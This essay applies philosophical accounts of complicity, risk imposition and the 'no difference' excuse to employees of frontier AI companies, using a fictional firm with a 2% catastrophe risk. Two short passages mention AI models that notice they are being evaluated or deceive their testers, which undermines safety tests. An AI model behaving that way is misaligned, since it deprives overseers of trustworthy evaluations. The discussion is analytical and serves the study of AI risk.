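# Complicity and the employees of frontier AI companies

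## The companies, the jobs and the question of shared blame

Complicity is responsibility for a wrong that other people commit, or that a group commits together. A getaway driver is complicit in a bank robbery, and most people would say that the clerk who sold the robbers the floor plan is too. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what makes someone complicit and about how much blame comes with it. Their disagreement now matters for employees of the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence, because some of these employees think the technology could kill everyone.

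Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. He had spent nearly seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, much of it studying risks from AI. In a public statement made as he joined, speaking only for himself, he put the probability that AI destroys the entire future of the human species at 10% or more. He thought that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing the disaster or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face this fact directly. He took the job anyway because he thought it might be the best way for him to help.

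Others at the company have given similar figures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that more senior employees worry more, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. These are the views of a few researchers who chose to speak, and they don't show what the staff as a whole believes.

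Anthropic also warned prospective investors in 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies going public list every danger they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe, but much better evidence that its employees have had the chance to know about these risks.

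Yet hardly any of these employees could stop the work alone. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reported that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. If one engineer resigns, another takes over the task. After a catastrophe, almost every employee could truthfully say that it would have happened without them. Each one therefore seems blameless, even though together they built the system that caused it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. When very many people contribute to an outcome, it becomes hard to find anyone responsible for it.

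*Excuses, excuses* (2025), an article on the professional identity of AI developers, examines the excuses this problem provides and finds the resulting situation morally unjustifiable. Its evidence comes from earlier studies in which researchers asked developers about their moral agency. The developers saw themselves as responsible for more than their job descriptions, but they had no strong professional community to scrutinize their choices. The finding concerns AI developers in general, most of whom build nothing that could end the world, but it suggests that developers themselves don't find "I only did my part" a satisfying description of their role.

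### Five kinds of work

A frontier AI company, or lab, trains the most capable general AI models of its time. A general model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about chemistry. Training is the long computation that adjusts the numbers inside a model until it does these things well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples of frontier companies. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared it was not on a path to develop AI safely, and the two companies have been close competitors ever since.

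These companies are also very new as employers. Anthropic had 940 staff at the end of 2024 (Weinberg, *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*) and roughly 2,300 a year later (Observer, *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout*, 2026). It had 5,300 in September 2026, so more than half of its workforce arrived within nine months, after Carlsmith had published his warning. OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, mostly by hiring in product development, engineering, research and sales, according to unnamed *Financial Times* sources cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount in 2026*.

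What the staff do all day varies a great deal, and five kinds of work matter here.

Producing a model starts with infrastructure. A large training run keeps many thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months. Infrastructure engineers write the software that divides the computation among the chips, and they restart it when hardware fails. Much of this skill would serve a weather model equally well. The work is also changing. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reported from the company's filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. Engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing what it produces. The average daily volume of code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 figure. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but if the change is even partly real,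 one engineer's decisions now have much wider effects than they used to.

Evaluators try to find out how dangerous a model is. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team stress-tests each new version of Claude, and most major AI companies have similar teams, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. The team checks whether the model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and how much it can do without human direction. But Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that a model may notice it is being evaluated, which limits what the company can learn about its safety, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). An evaluator can therefore do careful, honest work and still pass a model that is more dangerous than the tests showed.

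Product engineers turn a trained model into something people use and pay for, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. They may never work on training, but the income from their products helps pay for it. At Anthropic, where the Claude models are the main source of income, an engineer who improves the checkout page helps in a small way to fund the next model.

Policy staff represent the company to governments and help write its commitments about its own conduct. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company plans to monitor and reduce the risks of more capable models. Such internal rules matter more in this industry than in most. CBS News reported in November 2025 that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves.

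Safety researchers work on making models do what people intend, known as alignment, and on finding out what happens inside a model when it reaches a decision. Their share of the companies' effort is hard to measure. Business Standard reports that, by Anthropic's own count, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. One week is weak evidence, and computing power doesn't measure how many people are involved. Some 60 research teams at Anthropic were working on threats, safeguards and economic effects in late 2025. Safety work also overlaps with commercial work, because a model that reliably follows instructions is safer in one respect and sells better.

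Real jobs overlap more than these descriptions suggest, and a product unit can make safety decisions. Anthropic Labs, for example, incubates experimental products, and one of its two leaders is the company's former chief product officer. Observer reported that one of the unit's first major decisions was to withhold a model, Claude Mythos, from public release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

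### Harm, wrongdoing, blame and liability

People who ask whether AI employees are "responsible" for a danger may mean any of several things. For example, a pharmacist who hands over a bottle that the manufacturer has mislabelled, so that the patient dies, has caused harm in the sense that her act contributed to the death. But she has done nothing wrong if she made the checks a pharmacist ought to make. If she skips those checks because she wants her lunch, and the bottle happens to contain the right pills, she has acted wrongly but harmed nobody.

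A person is blameworthy for an act when the act was wrong and the person has no adequate excuse. If the pharmacist skipped the checks because a supervisor had falsely but convincingly assured her that a colleague had already made them, she still failed to do what she should have done, but her excuse removes most of the blame. Someone who offers an excuse admits the wrong and asks for less blame, whereas a justification is a claim that the act was not wrong in the circumstances. The pharmacist would have a justification if she skipped the checks because a patient would die within a minute without the drug.

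Legal liability, which means that a court can make someone pay or suffer punishment, overlaps only loosely with blame. In many places a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product even if everyone at the factory took proper care, while many plainly wrong acts, such as betraying a friend's confidence, break no law. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, and CBS News quotes its further admission that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In the worst case, no court would be left to hear a claim. Liability is therefore a poor guide to the moral question, since an engineer might deserve blame without being legally liable, or might have contributed to a disaster without deserving blame.

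### Complicity needs a principal

The people or groups who commit a wrong are its principals. An accomplice is complicit in a principal's wrong without committing it. In the bank robbery, the robbers are the principals and the clerk who sold the floor plan is an accomplice. The line can be hard to draw. If the driver planned the robbery with the others and waited outside as his part of the plan, one might well call him a co-principal, meaning that his act was part of the robbery itself and not merely a contribution to it. The line is hard to draw for employees too, because a company acts only through the people who work for it.

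The principal wrong is the wrong in which others may be complicit. For AI employees, it may be that their company imposes a risk of catastrophe on the rest of the world without adequate justification. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in November 2026 to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment to be confident that the company's systems are safe. A company that really did so might have a good answer to the charge.

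This matters for the staff because complicity is derivative, meaning that it depends on a wrong done by someone else or by the group. Suppose the driver waits outside the bank with the engine running, believing that he is helping with a robbery, while his friends go in and empty their own safe-deposit box. His belief that he was helping with a robbery reflects badly on him, but he cannot be complicit in a robbery that did not happen. Similarly, if a company is justified in training its next model, the engineer who keeps the chips running is not complicit in wrongful training, however uneasy she feels about it.

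The dependence has limits. An employee can do wrong regardless of what the company is doing. For example, an evaluator who falsifies a test report deceives the people who rely on it, even if the model turns out to be harmless. An excuse for the principal also does not automatically extend to the accomplice. Suppose a gang forces a bank manager to open the vault by threatening his family. The manager has an excuse, but a guard who learns of the plan and willingly helps for a share of the money does not, and he can still be complicit in the theft. Executives who misjudge a danger in good faith could likewise have an excuse that a better-informed subordinate lacks.

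If a company does wrong, it doesn't follow that everyone who works in its offices is complicit. The person who waters the office plants, for example, probably isn't. A complicit person must be linked to the principal wrong in some way, and accounts of complicity differ mainly over what that link is. It might be an intention to take part or a contribution to the result, and on some views approval or silence can be enough.

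### A fictional company and five of its employees

Arguments about real companies tend to get stuck on disputes over how likely a catastrophe is, what the executives know, and whether a rival would do worse. A fictional case lets us fix these facts. In this one, a frontier AI company with 3,000 employees is about to train its next model, which has a 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity. The company's own analysts produced the estimate, it is correct on the available evidence, and any employee can read it.

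These numbers are hypothetical and describe no actual company. The 2% is well below the figures that Carlsmith and Hubinger give, and below the 5% that the typical machine-learning researcher gave for extinction or a similarly severe outcome in a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, which Nolan cites. The figure is useful because an employee can sincerely call the model very probably safe, yet nobody would board an aircraft with a one-in-fifty chance of crashing, let alone put strangers on it without asking them.

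Five employees will stand for the five kinds of work.

- The infrastructure engineer keeps the chips running during training, has read the 2% estimate once and rarely thinks about it, and wants interesting technical problems and good pay.
- The evaluator tests the model for dangerous abilities before release, knows better than most colleagues how much the tests can miss, and wants to catch a dangerous model in time.
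- The product engineer builds the coding assistant that brings in most of the revenue, has seen the estimate but suspects that it is too high, and wants the product to beat its rivals.
- The policy officer presents the company's case to lawmakers, knows both the estimate and the arguments that executives use to defend the risk, and wants regulation that binds every company without putting this one at a disadvantage.
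- The safety researcher looks for ways to make the model follow human intentions, accepts the estimate and thinks that nobody should be running such a risk, and wants to bring it down.

The stipulated 2% risk doesn't show how much any of the five adds to the danger. Dividing it equally among 3,000 people gives each of them one chance in 150,000, but an equal split doesn't measure what each person contributes. The training run would very likely go ahead with 2,999 employees, and the safety researcher may be lowering the total risk. The 2% also doesn't by itself make the company a wrongdoer. Its executives argue that a less careful rival would otherwise build the same model first. If that argument succeeds, the company commits no principal wrong for the five to share in.

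## The wrong that employees might share in: imposing a risk of catastrophe

The case against a frontier AI company comes down to a short argument:

1. The company exposes everyone to a substantial risk of death.
2. These people have not consented to the risk.
3. The benefits do not justify the risk to them.
4. Therefore, the company wrongs them.

If the argument is sound, the company wrongs people by risking their lives, even if no catastrophe occurs.

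Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses an analogy to defend a version of the view that imposing a risk of catastrophe is wrong. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was still unreleased at the time. A useful product is worth far more than five minutes, but the release would put eight billion people at risk, nobody can calculate the odds, and those people are not asked, as the taxi passengers are.

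### How large the risk is

Published views of the risk run from practically nothing to near certainty. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book about superhuman AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Häggström reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a range of 10 to 25% in a 2023 interview, and his own estimate is well into double digits. Hubinger said more than 10%, and the typical researcher in the AI Impacts survey said 5%. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent or threaten humanity's existence on their own, because he thinks their abilities are too uneven and limited.

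These people aren't all estimating the same thing. Hubinger means the death of every human within ten years, while the survey asked about extinction or something similarly severe. More importantly, the estimates cover the risk from AI as a whole, but the argument depends on how much risk one company adds. Nobody has measured that. It could be much smaller than the total, or even negative if the company makes its rivals safer.

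Having only guesses like these to go on doesn't obviously clear the company of wronging people. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines checking a revolver carefully enough to say he knows it is unloaded. If somebody then points it at his head and asks whether she may pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no, because evidence that is good enough for putting the gun in a drawer isn't good enough for pulling the trigger with it aimed at someone's head.

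Häggström therefore puts the burden of proof on the developers, and he thinks their safety tests can't meet it. No finite set of tests covers everything users will ask of a model. The results are also of little use if the model can deceive its testers, and the tests can't rule that out without relying on the model's honesty. His conclusion that current testing is bankrupt seems too strong, since a company still learns something when a model fails a test, though it learns much less when the model passes.

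This dispute doesn't arise for the fictional company, because its 2% estimate is correct by stipulation. If the catastrophe would kill half of humanity, each person's chance of dying from the training run is 1%, the same as in the taxi. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed limits on lethal risks are one in 100,000 and one in a million. The risk from the training run is a thousand times the higher limit.

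### Consent from eight billion people

The problem with the consent premise is that hardly anybody gets consent from everyone they put at risk. Hansson points out that if actual consent were necessary, you could veto your neighbour's driving, she could veto the coal fire that heats your house, and everyone would block everyone else. Häggström accepts that technological progress would halt if every project needed the informed consent of everyone affected, as a surgeon needs a patient's.

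He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know something about it. He saw nothing of the kind in 2025. A company might reply that elected governments know what it is doing and have let it carry on, but this is weak authorisation, because a legislature that passes no law may not have considered the matter, and American voters can't consent on behalf of Indonesians.

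William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years before resigning, proposes a more practical standard in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He argues that companies should seek the broadest legitimate authority that the circumstances allow, ideally including people outside the United States. At a minimum, the decision should involve people without a conflict of interest. The fictional company doesn't meet even this minimum, because it publishes its estimate to its own staff, whose jobs all depend on going ahead.

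The premise therefore holds in a weaker form, that no legitimate procedure has authorised the risk. That alone doesn't make imposing it wrong, because people may drive to the shops without a vote even though driving puts others at risk. Whether it is wrong depends largely on whether the benefits are enough to justify the risk.

### Benefits, and who receives them

Häggström describes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's idea of a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%, arguing that many other things threaten to destroy humanity and AI might save us from them.

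The fictional training run is exactly at this limit. But Aaronson was talking about AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against accepting that much risk with every release. If each new model carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases, a number that several companies together would soon reach.

Saunders would set the bar much higher. He holds that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. In his example, some physicists had worried that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and he could accept the test because they calculated that this was extremely unlikely. He would probably have found a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom too high, and the fictional company's risk is twenty times that.

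Saunders also wants a large margin for error. He thinks benefits 1.1 times the harms don't justify a gamble, but benefits ten times the harms might, if independent reviewers agree and the company is confident that it hasn't made a tenfold mistake. He offers these as rough figures. One can object that caution also kills people, because a delayed cure comes too late for some patients. Saunders answers that he fears the harms of action more than those of inaction when a failure would be impossible to undo.

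The option of waiting also reduces how much the benefits should count. In his statement on joining Anthropic, Carlsmith argued that medical and economic gains don't currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Even a purely selfish person would probably do better to wait a few years for safer methods. If so, the company can credit itself only with the value of having a cure for cancer sooner, not with the cure's whole value. Newport goes further, claiming that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop work on their most dangerous kind of agent with almost no loss of projected revenue, though he gives no figures.

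The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* notes that simply adding up expected benefits makes no moral distinction between exposing yourself to a danger for some advantage and exposing someone else to it. In Hansson's example of a polluting factory in Sweden, the country as a whole may gain more than it loses, but the neighbours bear all the health risk and get a small share of the money. This is why Premise 3 refers to the risk *to them*. Large total benefits don't refute it unless they also give the company a justification it could offer the people who might die.

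### Why a risk can be wrong when nothing happens

If the company trains its model and everything goes well, what has it done to anyone? *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (Bowen 2022) starts with a smaller case. A woman enters her housemate's room, points a revolver at the sleeping housemate and plays one round of Russian roulette. The gun doesn't fire, and she never does it again. Almost everyone thinks what she did matters morally, but philosophers disagree about why.

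Claire Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, holds that risk is itself a harm. People want not to be at risk, and frustrating that desire makes them worse off even if they never learn of the risk. On this view, the fictional company harms all eight billion people as soon as training begins. A careful driver also slightly harms every pedestrian she passes, so the view needs a further principle to explain why she may keep driving.

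Bowen denies that risk is itself a harm. He argues that people want to avoid risk because they want to avoid injury, and that frustrating such a derivative desire isn't in itself bad for them. He also argues that counting risk as a harm gives strange totals. Suppose two people receive an electric shock that does 100 units of harm, and one had a 50% chance of receiving it while the other had a 25% chance. If risk is a separate harm in proportion to its size, the first has suffered 150 units and the second 125, although they had the same shock. Finkelstein replies that the injury absorbs the risk. But then the shock leaves the first victim only 50 units worse off than escaping it would have, and the second 75, which is also strange. Bowen's objections look strong, but they don't show that the company does nothing wrong. He thinks that risk matters morally without being a harm, so a company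 could wrong someone it never harms.

John Oberdiek, whose view Bowen also discusses, considers how risk takes away people's options. A trap in a field takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody ever steps on it. A passing car does this to a stretch of road for only a few seconds, so the loss is trivial. The training run is more like a trap under every field, since nobody can choose a career or a country outside its reach. Bowen answers that playing roulette with a baby is plainly wrong, though a baby has no autonomous choices to lose. Also, if the sleeping housemate survives, she still has all her future options, as humanity does if the model turns out to be harmless.

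A simpler explanation would be that people have a right not to be put at risk, but a strict right of this kind forbids driving as well as the training run. According to Bowen, Judith Jarvis Thomson saw the appeal of such a right but denied that it exists. If she is correct, neither the driver nor the company violates a right merely by creating a risk, and any wrong must have another source. Alternatively, the right could apply only above some probability, perhaps one in 100,000, which would condemn the company but permit most car journeys. Hansson reports Robert Nozick's objection that a tradition on which stealing a single pin violates a right sets no minimum harm for a violation, so it has no principled way to set a minimum probability either.

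Hansson's own proposal, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), keeps the right but lets other considerations override it. Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving passes this test, at least roughly, because motorists endanger one another and even people who don't drive eat food that arrives by lorry. The fictional company would have much more trouble passing. A farmer in Malawi bears the same 1% chance of death as the company's shareholders, but she imposes nothing comparable on them and has no guarantee of a share in the gains. Rival AI companies do exchange risks with one another, but they also impose them on everyone else. Even if the company spread the benefits very widely, it would still have to show that the farmer is better off taking the gamble now.

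Contractualists think an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle that permits it, so they ask how the company could justify the risk to each person. If they judge by the eventual outcome, driving looks indefensible, because it will certainly kill somebody, and her complaint far outweighs any one driver's convenience. Victims of an AI catastrophe would have the same sort of complaint. Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, instead judges by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. That makes driving easy to defend, since nearly everyone gains from a rule that allows it.

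Frick's contractualist approach goes by the strongest individual claim and doesn't add claims together, which makes the 2% case less clear than one might expect. A healthy ten-year-old can complain that she faces a 1% chance of death for benefits she could have had later and more safely. But a patient with a year to live can't wait, and if the model offered her a 10% chance of a cure, her claim in favour of training would arguably be stronger than the child's claim against it. It may therefore be harder to condemn the company on contractualist grounds than some hope, although no company can promise a particular patient anything like 10%.

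*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that low odds should weaken a complaint only if they are objective, and not if they merely reflect someone's ignorance. The odds in a fair lottery are objective, but a sealed bottle either contains poison or doesn't, and any odds we give it reflect our ignorance. Much of the uncertainty about AI may be like our uncertainty about the bottle. The company's training method may reliably produce a hostile model without anyone having found out yet. People would then have a complaint at nearly full strength, and the company couldn't weaken it by pointing to the 2%.

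Of these accounts, Hansson's handles the two cases together best. Without relying on an arbitrary cutoff, it explains why driving is acceptable, and it identifies something the company would have to change.

### Would people be safer without the company?

The executives argue that a less careful rival would otherwise build the model first, and this could defeat the whole case that imposing the risk is wrong. Carlsmith thinks only an argument of this type could justify trying to build superintelligence now. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he is less sure of this than he would like.

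A company that is more careful than its rivals lowers the total risk only if it also replaces them or makes them safer. If a rival's model would carry an independent 5% risk, and the rival gives up because the company gets there first, total risk falls from 5% to the 2% from the company's own model. If the rival trains its model anyway, the two risks combine to about 6.9%, and the company has made everyone less safe. If the company also published safety research that cut the rival's risk to 2.5%, the total would be roughly 4.5%, which is still lower than the original 5%.

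History gives some reason for doubt. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and then the founders of Anthropic and later of xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group could have offered the same defence, and together they have produced a race among four companies. This suggests that founders are prone to believe the defence whether or not it is true, although the latest careful entrant may still be right about its own effect, given that the others already exist.

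Saunders suggests ways to tell whether a company is racing because it must. Such a company will check how close its rivals are, try negotiation even if success seems unlikely, and write down the conditions under which it would stop. If it stopped, it could keep its models at their present level of ability and work on making them more reliable. Saunders saw few of these signs at OpenAI, though he gives the company partial credit for one unsuccessful attempt at an alternative to racing. His account covers only his time there.

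If the defence succeeds, the principal wrong may disappear. Everyone, including people who never agreed to anything, is safer because the company exists, and on Hansson's or Frick's account it is hard to see what complaint they have left. But the company has to make people safer than its best available alternative would, not just safer than they would be if it didn't exist. If the taxi driver jumps the bridge because a drunk colleague would otherwise have taken the same passengers over it at a 5% risk, they are better off with him. Whether he wrongs them still depends on whether he could have braked without handing them over to the colleague.

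### Who imposes the risk

Häggström writes both of Altman's choice and of the leading companies' choice. If there is a wrong, whether Altman or the companies commit it hardly matters for his purposes, but it matters a good deal for employees.

The executives are the natural candidates for principals in this wrong, because they make the decisions. Saunders reports that under OpenAI's early safety framework the chief executive, Sam Altman, was the main judge of whether a system was safe enough to deploy, and could overrule the internal advisory group. On this view Altman is a principal in the ordinary sense, as a bank robber is.

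A company's decision can differ from what its executives individually want. Suppose three executives agree to train a model only if the benefits are large and a careless rival is close. The first accepts both claims, the second accepts only the claim about benefits, and the third accepts only the claim about the rival. Each claim wins a vote by two to one, so the company trains the model, although two executives think the conditions aren't met. Cases like this lead some philosophers to treat a company as an agent in its own right, with plans that outlast the people who made them. The danger is that executives will use this view to avoid blame. The sensible position is that the company and its executives can both be principals, since blaming one doesn't reduce how much the other can be blamed.

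One could also say that the workforce imposes the risk together, since executives can't train a model by themselves. Employees sometimes influence the decision too. OpenAI committed not to release systems in its higher risk categories unless it could reduce the risk, after Saunders and several colleagues argued that it should. Still, most of the 3,000 people at the fictional company never took part in deciding anything, and some joined last week, so it is a stretch to say that a payroll clerk in her first week is imposing a risk of catastrophe.

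The infrastructure engineer is harder to classify. If the principal is the company or its executives, she is at most an accomplice, and calling her one requires explaining what links her to their wrong. If the people who carry out the training run impose the risk together, she is a co-principal, because keeping the chips running is part of imposing it.

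## Making no difference

Whether the infrastructure engineer is an accomplice or a co-principal, she has the same thing to say for herself. If she had never taken the job, the company would have trained the same model and the world would face the same 2% risk. Her defence runs as follows:

1. The outcome would have been the same without me.
2. Nobody is to blame for an outcome that would have been the same without them.
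3. Therefore, I am not to blame for it.

The outcome may be a catastrophe or, if none has happened, the risk of one. The argument also has a forward-looking version, in which someone concludes that she has no reason to refuse to take part. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, notes that one can resist it either by denying that the individual makes no difference or by granting that she makes none and denying that this settles what she should do.

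People who assert the first premise may mean any of three things. The engineer may mean that her part is too small to affect anything, that the outcome is overdetermined because what other people did was already enough to bring it about, or that someone else would have taken her job and done the same work. A chief engineer whose design made the whole training run possible can't say that her part was small, but she might be right that the next candidate would have produced much the same design.

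### Too small to matter

The philosopher Jonathan Glover used a story about bandits, retold in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), to attack the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. A hundred bandits raid a village, tie up the hundred villagers, and each eat one villager's lunch. A week later they come back with moral qualms and notice that every plate holds a hundred beans, and that nobody could tell a lunch of a hundred beans from one of ninety-nine. So this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but every bandit can say that he did no noticeable harm to anyone.

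Glover thought this was absurd. According to the course notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), he concluded that we should count each bandit's harm as a fraction of the total rather than as zero, so each bandit's share is one lunch. This seems right about the food, since the village would have had a hundred more beans if one bandit had stayed at home. It is less clearly right about hunger, because those beans would have gone to a hundred different people, none of whom would have felt any less hungry.

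Derek Parfit's case of the harmless torturers makes the problem harder because the only harm is what the victim feels. In the version Nefsky uses, a victim is wired to a machine with a thousand settings, and each of a thousand torturers turns the dial up by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference between any setting and the next. By the last setting he is in agony, yet each torturer can say that the victim would have been in just as much pain without that one notch.

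Kagan (2011) replies in *Do I Make a Difference* that no such case can exist. If we ask the victim at the lowest setting whether he is in pain, he says no. If each setting felt exactly the same as the one before, he would have to give the same answer all the way up to the thousandth, where he is in agony. So at least one notch must change how he feels. The change may be very slight, and he might only report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. But each torturer still risks turning a notch that makes a difference.

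Nefsky is not persuaded. Venkatesh (2023) explains in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* that Kagan's reasoning resembles the sorites paradox, in which no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap, although enough grains plainly do. Nefsky thinks everyone faces this puzzle, and that Kagan can't use it to refute a description he dislikes. The philosopher Mattias Gunnemyr adds that the victim may not be able to perceive the thresholds Kagan has found. If only perceptible differences matter morally, a torturer who crosses such a threshold may still have done no harm that counts.

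AI employees can't get much help from this dispute. The torturers' defence depends on the idea that pain too slight to feel isn't bad for anyone, but a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and an employee changes how likely it is rather than making it slightly worse. Nobody would notice if the risk rose by one in 150,000, but a risk can matter without being noticed, as in the revolver case, where the housemate was asleep.

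### A small chance of a large harm

Kagan's better-known argument covers harms of this all-or-nothing kind. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25, and the farm raises 25 more in miserable conditions to replace them. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who doesn't know how many chickens the shop will sell has a one in 25 chance of causing an extra order of 25. On average, she adds one chicken's worth of suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered a new bird after every sale.

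Kagan points out that whether a customer makes a difference depends on the shop's total sales for the day, not on whether she is the 25th to buy. If the shop sells exactly 25 chickens, each of the 25 customers makes a difference, because without her the butcher would not have ordered the crate. If it sells 67, no customer makes a difference, not even the person who bought the 50th, because the next customer would have taken her place.

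The same reasoning gives a surprisingly large figure for the fictional company. Suppose, for simplicity, that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. A 2% chance of this amounts to 160 million expected deaths, which is the number who would die multiplied by the probability of the catastrophe. Suppose also that each of the 3,000 employees has an equal chance of being the one whose absence would have stopped the training run. Each then adds about 0.00067 percentage points to the risk, or about 53,000 expected deaths. This figure measures how bad the gamble is and doesn't predict the actual death toll, which would be either zero or eight billion. The figure halves if the catastrophe would kill only half of humanity.

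If the figure were right, hardly any salary or interesting technical problem could justify taking the job. But the figure depends on not knowing where the threshold lies. Kagan admits that a customer who knew that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day could buy one without making any chicken worse off, though he thinks such cases are rare.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks they are common. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to a neighbour, who burns them. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. A purchase would add one shirt to production on average only if it had a one-in-5,000 chance of triggering that increase. Sales always fall well short of 18,000, so the chance is far smaller, and a customer's expected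 effect on production is practically zero. Budolfson believes real supply chains have similar slack, and that what matters is how reliable the slack is, even if there is much less of it than Richard has.

A large AI company has slack too. Engineers cover for colleagues on holiday, and the schedule for a training run probably allows for some delay. But the stakes are much higher than in the T-shirt business. Even if the chance that the run depends on a particular engineer is one in a million, her expected effect is still 160 deaths. Even with slack, one employee is also more likely to affect the quality of the work than the decision to go ahead. If an evaluator overlooks a dangerous ability, there may be no one else to catch it.

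### An average share is not an effect

The figure of 53,000 is an average. The defence is about an employee's marginal effect, which is the risk if she does the job minus the risk if she doesn't, and this can differ enormously from the average.

Suppose a training run carries a risk of two percentage points and would stop if any one of ten specialists left. Each specialist's marginal effect is then the full two points, and the ten effects add up to twenty, although the run's total risk is only two. Now suppose the company employs twelve such specialists when ten would be enough. Any one of them could leave without stopping the run, so each marginal effect is zero, and so is the sum, even though the twelve together make the run possible. Splitting the risk equally gives each specialist about 0.2 points in both cases, which is far from the marginal effect in either.

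Kagan rejects equal shares as a measure of what a person does, using an example from Parfit. Five people save 25 lives, when four of them would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person would count as doing better by joining in than by saving one stranger whom nobody else could reach. But 26 people would have lived if she had gone to the stranger, so choosing by equal shares would lead her to save fewer people.

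Shares may still be useful. A court might reasonably use them to divide compensation among polluters, and perhaps blame for something already done can be divided in the same way. But then an employee's share describes her membership in a group that imposes a risk, and anyone who blames her on that basis has to explain why membership is enough. They can't do so by citing the number of expected deaths.

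### When the outcome is already settled

Overdetermination raises a different difficulty for the no-difference defence. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) mentions a case in which one person is going to shoot a victim dead no matter what. A second person knows this and shoots at the same moment, causing no extra pain. Because both fired, the victim would still have died if either one had held back. If the no-difference defence were sound, both killers could use it, and nobody would be to blame for the death.

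This is a strong reason to reject the defence's second premise, at least in its general form. It would be very odd to tell the victim's family that nobody is to blame for his death, though a defender could say it is enough that each shooter is to blame for trying to kill him.

Nefsky warns against treating every collective harm like this one. She separates closed cases, where the outcome is already settled, from open ones, where it still depends on what people do. In Parfit's open case, ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart that will carry it to ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man only an extra drop. In Nefsky's closed version, a reliable machine will fill the rest of the cart no matter how much people give. She thinks people have much more reason to add their pints when there is no machine, even though a single pint seems to make no difference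 in either version.

The fictional training run is an open case, because nothing has settled whether there will be a catastrophe, and the run would probably stall if a third of the infrastructure engineers refused to work on it. An employee who says that the model is coming anyway is assuming that her colleagues will keep working, and each of them may be assuming the same about her. She can still be right that her own refusal would change nothing.

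### Someone else would take the job

In what Venkatesh calls pre-emption, if one person doesn't act, another does something equivalent. The standard example is Bernard Williams's chemist, who is offered a job in weapons research that would otherwise go to someone keener. Pre-emption doesn't depend on the size of anyone's part. Appealing to a small chance of making a difference doesn't help here, because if somebody is certain to fill a post, taking it doesn't make the work any more likely to get done.

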